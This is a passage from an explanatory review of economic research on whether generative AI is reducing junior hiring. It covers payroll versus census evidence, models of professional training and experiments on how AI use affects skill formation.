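The two studies use different samples and define "junior" differently, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. One sample consists of online profiles from four countries, and the other of American employers that use ADP, most of them fairly large. Revelio Labs infers seniority from job titles and work histories, whereas the Stanford economists go by age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer can therefore be junior by Revelio's definition but not by the Stanford one.

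Both results have weaknesses. In the payroll version, the AI estimate with remote work included was already −0.6 in 2018, measured against 2019, when no generative AI was in use, which suggests that the yearly figures vary for reasons other than AI. Lambert and Schindler could check their result against actual remote work but not against actual use of AI. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced their junior share of hires by about one percentage point more than similar firms. But the Stanford team cites other research finding that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards, so some of that difference could be due to AI.

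In the main payroll comparison, controlling for remote work reduces the difference from 17.9 points to 15.2. Young workers also fell behind in exposed occupations that people cannot do from home. Remote work therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap among ADP's clients, though it may explain a good part of the wider fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out a strong effect of AI on jobs, and their evidence covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

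### Education

Controlling for education reduces the payroll estimate far more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed quintiles falls from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points, and the smaller estimate is only marginally significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work lowers it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the sample of firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, controlling for education alone reduces the difference from 19.3 to 5.9 points.

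Which estimate is better depends on why occupations with many graduates are doing badly. If the cause is that the pandemic disrupted graduates' schooling, or that there are too many graduates for the available jobs, the smaller estimate is better, because the larger one includes a problem that all graduates share. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, a high share of graduates in an occupation is partly a sign that AI can do the work, and controlling for that share removes some of the effect the economists want to measure. The Stanford team treats the two estimates as the ends of a range.

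Comparing occupations with similar levels of education only partly separates the effects of AI from problems specific to graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed, which a problem specific to graduates cannot explain. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. The payroll records therefore give only weak grounds for singling out AI as the cause of the decline in graduates' first jobs, which are at the centre of the public argument.

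*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compares young graduates with young people who have no four-year degree. The graduates work in occupations much more exposed to AI, but unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates. The comparison misses graduates who settle for jobs that don't need a degree, since they count as employed, but the share of recent graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly.

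### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

The gap is also much smaller outside ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared those records with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at ADP's clients grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed. In the survey, the difference was 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

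The two sources agree in one part of the economy and clash in another:

| Sector | Difference at ADP's clients | Difference in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

Professional, information and financial services employ 34% of the young workers in ADP's records but only 22% of those in the survey, so the payroll total gives extra weight to the sector with the largest decline. The Census Bureau advises against comparing the survey's totals across years because it changed how it weights the 2024 answers after revising its immigration estimates. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's difference to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. Young people who no longer find work at ADP's clients may also be finding it at firms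 outside the sample.

The 19% gap is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country. The agreement in professional, information and financial services is good evidence of a real decline there, whatever caused it. ADP supplied the data, supports the Stanford laboratory financially and may review the paper to protect confidential information. A payroll company has no obvious reason to want this result, but outsiders cannot obtain the individual records to check the result.

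### Unemployment and the Danish evidence

Unemployment figures for the whole workforce show no sign of an effect from AI. Since 2022 the US unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, according to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. This counts against large job losses across all ages, but it could easily hide higher unemployment among beginners. If young people made up 8% of exposed workers and their unemployment rate rose by 3 points, the rate for the whole group would rise by only 0.24 points.

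Most American studies lack records of who uses AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' AI use to government employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues report that a second round, published in July 2026, still found no measurable effect on earnings, even though nearly all workers used chatbots in workplaces that support them. SIEPR adds that AI changed which tasks workers did and how they spent their time.

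Earnings and hours data cover only people who already have a job, so on their own they would miss a graduate whom nobody hired. But the Danish economists also compared workplaces. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that employment of early-career workers had fallen in Denmark too, and that workplaces that adopted AI accounted for none of the fall. That conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell at American adopters. The Danish economists measured AI use more directly, by asking workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters as firms that recruit people to build AI into their operations, which is rarer than giving staff a chatbot and probably changes the work more.

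## Whether automating junior tasks removes the way expertise is built

The studies so far measure jobs, hours and pay, but not what young workers learn. Routine junior work has traditionally given beginners practice and paid for their training. AI could remove either of these without removing the other.

### Routine work as payment

In the 1960s, the Chicago economist Gary Becker described why employers hesitate to pay for training in skills that are also useful to other employers. A firm that spends years turning a graduate into a good lawyer can lose her to a rival that spent nothing. Few graduates can pay for the training themselves. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explains that professional firms get round this by paying juniors less than their routine work is worth and using the difference to cover the cost of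 teaching them. A law firm, for example, can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review.

Suppose a junior's routine work brings in $130,000 a year, her salary is $80,000, and she takes up $40,000 worth of senior staff's time. The firm makes $10,000 a year from employing her, even if a rival hires her the day her training ends. If AI can do much of the same work and the value of her work falls to $90,000, the firm loses $30,000 a year. It would have to cut her salary to $50,000 to break even, and if she can't live on that, it will hire somebody with experience instead.

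Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, turned this bargain into a model in which AI has two opposing effects. It takes over basic work, so beginners must know more before they are of any use. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which leaves more to gain from training. The outcome depends on

ratio = (output of a fully trained worker) / (output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI).

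If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI, and its length is fixed. If the ratio is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) uses an older definition of the ratio, which divides by what AI produces on its own.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. A junior works unpaid for T years and can leave at any time, earning from then on whatever his knowledge lets him produce. To keep him, the senior has to hold some knowledge back, so that finishing is always worth at least as much as leaving. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that "the master is training you slowly on purpose". If the interest rate is r and a fully trained worker produces K a year, the junior's output can rise by only r a year towards K, starting from K × e^(−rT). All his unpaid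 work is then worth

T × K × e^(−rT)

to the senior at the outset. This is largest when T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. Over that time the junior's output grows by a factor of e. The senior therefore does best by teaching about 37% of the trade (1/e) at once and the rest slowly. If AI already outperforms anyone who knows that much, the senior must teach more at the start and has less left to trade for work. Training then lasts ln(ratio)/r years.

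| | Fully trained worker | Novice who just outperforms AI | Ratio | Length of training at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 10 years |
| Better AI | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 years |
| Better still | 3.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 years |

In the second row, AI makes trained workers 20% more productive but raises the standard beginners must meet by 50%. Training can still be worthwhile then. As the ratio approaches 1, the senior's gain shrinks towards zero, and any fixed cost of taking on a trainee is enough to end the arrangement. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, also sees the greatest risk of training collapsing where onboarding is expensive.

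The result depends on the assumption that juniors cannot pay cash, borrow, or make a binding promise to repay the firm later. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some years after qualifying, or that governments could offer grants and loans, though he considers both costly. Universities could also train students until AI no longer outperforms them. A senior professional's judgement is hard to price, so a firm would struggle to tell whether it is above or below 2.72.

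### Who learns from whom

Training can get worse even if firms hire as many beginners as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model in which each novice works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices accept lower pay to work for the best experts, but pay cannot fall below zero and novices have no savings with which to buy a place, so the top experts have more applicants than they need.

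In a simple example, there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each project needs one expert and four novices, so the best 25 experts employ all the novices. If AI takes over half the routine work, each project needs only two novices. The best 25 experts now employ 50 of them, and the other 50 go to the next 25 experts, who previously could not profitably hire anyone. Every novice still has a job, and output rises at first because twice as many projects are under way, but half of the next generation has learned from weaker experts.

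The model's long-run growth depends on how many novices each expert takes on and how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else, it grows by a factor of n^(1/α) each generation, where n is the number of novices per expert and α is smaller when the best experts are further ahead. With α = 4, skill grows by 41% per generation if each expert takes on four novices and by 19% if each takes on two.

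AI could also have the opposite effect by saving experts time. An expert whose project needs two novices instead of four teaches as many people as before if she runs two projects at once. If she runs three, she teaches more, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, perhaps because current AI saves experts too little time or because their attention is limited.

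These growth figures should not be taken literally, because in the basic model all progress comes from copying the best mentors. Ide's extensions allow people to innovate on their own. The basic model also does not allow for an expert teaching each novice better when she has two than when she has four.

Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of AI moving juniors to weaker mentors, but cites research showing that where people start their careers affects their skills and earnings for years. Graduates whom ADP's clients no longer hire may find work elsewhere but still end up worse trained if the firms that stopped hiring them provided better training.

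### Routine work as practice

Robotic surgery is a precedent for trainees keeping their posts but losing practice. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared traditional and robotic operations at American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, a trainee works with both hands beside the surgeon. With a robot, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything from a console, so trainees mostly watched. Only a minority became competent, and they did so by unofficial means, such as specialising early and operating with little supervision.

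Experiments with generative AI have found both losses and gains in learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster.

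Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. More than half of the participants, whom Anthropic describes as mostly junior, had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows more about how experienced programmers learn a new tool than about how beginners learn to program.

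Using AI can reduce what people remember days or weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 120 participants in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), which tested 55 students, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of their own code after 48 hours, compared with 4% of the others. But on one of the tasks, students without AI worked for an average of 11.4 minutes and those with AI for 5.9, so the AI users may have remembered less partly because they spent less time on the work.

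With study time held equal, AI can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The average effect in 14 other studies was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations. At work, however, people often use AI to finish sooner, and so spend less time learning.

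Contractor and Reyes also found that the few students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays, but a week later wrote no better than students who had never had AI. These students also chose how to use AI, so six experiments reviewed by the two economists provide better evidence. The experiments steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of the six. So the way people use AI probably does affect what they learn, and a junior with a deadline has good reason to use it in the way they learn least from.

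### Evidence from workplaces

The most encouraging workplace study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a large software company as the company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by about 15% on average and by 34% among novices. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains, which suggests that they had learned from it. Garicano argues that the tool passed on the best agents' tacit knowledge. If so, AI can do some of the teaching that human experts do in both models.

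Garicano reconciles this study with the fall in young people's employment by distinguishing AI that advises a worker from AI that works alone. The support agents in the study still wrote to customers themselves, whereas a company that lets AI answer customers directly has no novices doing that work who could learn from it.

A trial with patent lawyers comes closer to the kind of expertise at issue. According to the newsletter The Signal, David Autor of MIT and six co-authors randomly assigned access to an AI tool among 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Juniors improved most while they had the tool. When everyone then worked without it, the lawyers who had used AI still outperformed the rest by 0.32 standard deviations on average, so it had not eroded their skills overall. The lasting gain was among senior lawyers, at 0.45 standard deviations. Among juniors, AI led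 to more good work and more poor work, and Contractor and Reyes report that it did not improve their unaided performance overall. Autor and his co-authors suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI's help can give them lasting skill. That would make AI a poor substitute for early training, even though it did not make the typical junior worse.

AI may help students learn under the right conditions. In a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, those who used AI early in an exercise performed better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*.

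Much of this evidence concerns older AI. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, as did Contractor and Reyes, and the customer-support assistant is older than ChatGPT. Today's agents can complete whole tasks by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more, because some of their participants learned by working out what to ask. However, newer models may explain things better. Three months is also a short time in a profession that takes years to learn.

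### Whether junior jobs will change instead

Optimists expect AI to open professions to more people. One way AI could do this is by reducing the skill a task requires, which helps less skilled workers most. The economists Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt call this simplification. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that more people could do valuable work in law, health care and software if they had suitable training and AI tools. They also warn that AI could make many people's expertise less valuable while making a few people's more valuable.

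The effect depends on which tasks AI removes from a job. In earlier research on automation, Autor and Thompson found that when machines took over an occupation's simple tasks, wages rose but employment fell, because the remaining work required more expertise. Wages fell and employment grew when machines took over the expert tasks, as when satellite navigation let people drive taxis without memorising the streets. An AI that reviews documents for a law firm removes simple work and leaves a job that fewer beginners can do. One that gives a novice sound legal advice lets more people do the work, but makes years of training less worthwhile.

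Employers could instead give beginners harder work from the start. An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) describes new recruits making judgement calls early on and reviewing what AI produces. The Strada Institute for the Future of Work, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders in March 2026. Of these, 42% said AI had increased the analytical and judgement-based part of entry-level jobs, and 41% said it had reduced routine tasks. But 33% said it had reduced foundational or skill-building tasks, as the pessimists fear. In technology companies the three figures were 60%, 54% and 38%. Reviewing AI's work also requires spotting errors, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

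The survey shows a better picture of entry-level hiring than the payroll records do. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% reported an increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% a decrease, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are shares of employers, so they don't show how many jobs were gained or lost. They also include employers in construction and hospitality, where AI can do little of the work. By contrast, in a Graduate Management Admission Council survey of 600 recruiters, reported by Fortune (2026), a third of employers said they were replacing entry-level jobs with AI.

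Firms that have expanded junior hiring tend to use AI to move beginners on to more complex work, while firms that cut junior hiring because of AI mainly automate routine tasks, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026). Companies that had built AI into their whole strategy were also more likely to report hiring more beginners. Firms can therefore combine AI with junior hiring, but AI may not be the reason they hired, because a growing company can afford both new technology and new staff.

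Optimists also expect firms to resume hiring beginners once they foresee a shortage of seniors. Ide cites a model by Friebel and co-authors in which AI leads to hiring freezes, followed by swings as firms adjust. Such a recovery could take years, because a firm that hires no beginners in 2026 may not notice the gap until it needs experienced staff in 2031. Even a firm that foresees the shortage can hope to hire people its rivals have trained. If enough firms do this, the shortage happens anyway. Higher pay for seniors makes training more valuable, but it also makes poaching more tempting.

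Simulated practice could reduce the need for firms to train people on real work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "missing junior loop", in which people stop becoming experts because they have no routine work to learn from, but it also suggests that AI could generate practice cases and help people learn faster than they would on the job. Faster learning is most plausible where a simulation can reproduce the work and show learners what they got wrong. For example, a trainee can practise finding errors planted in a contract, but it is harder to simulate learning which clause a particular client will refuse to give up.
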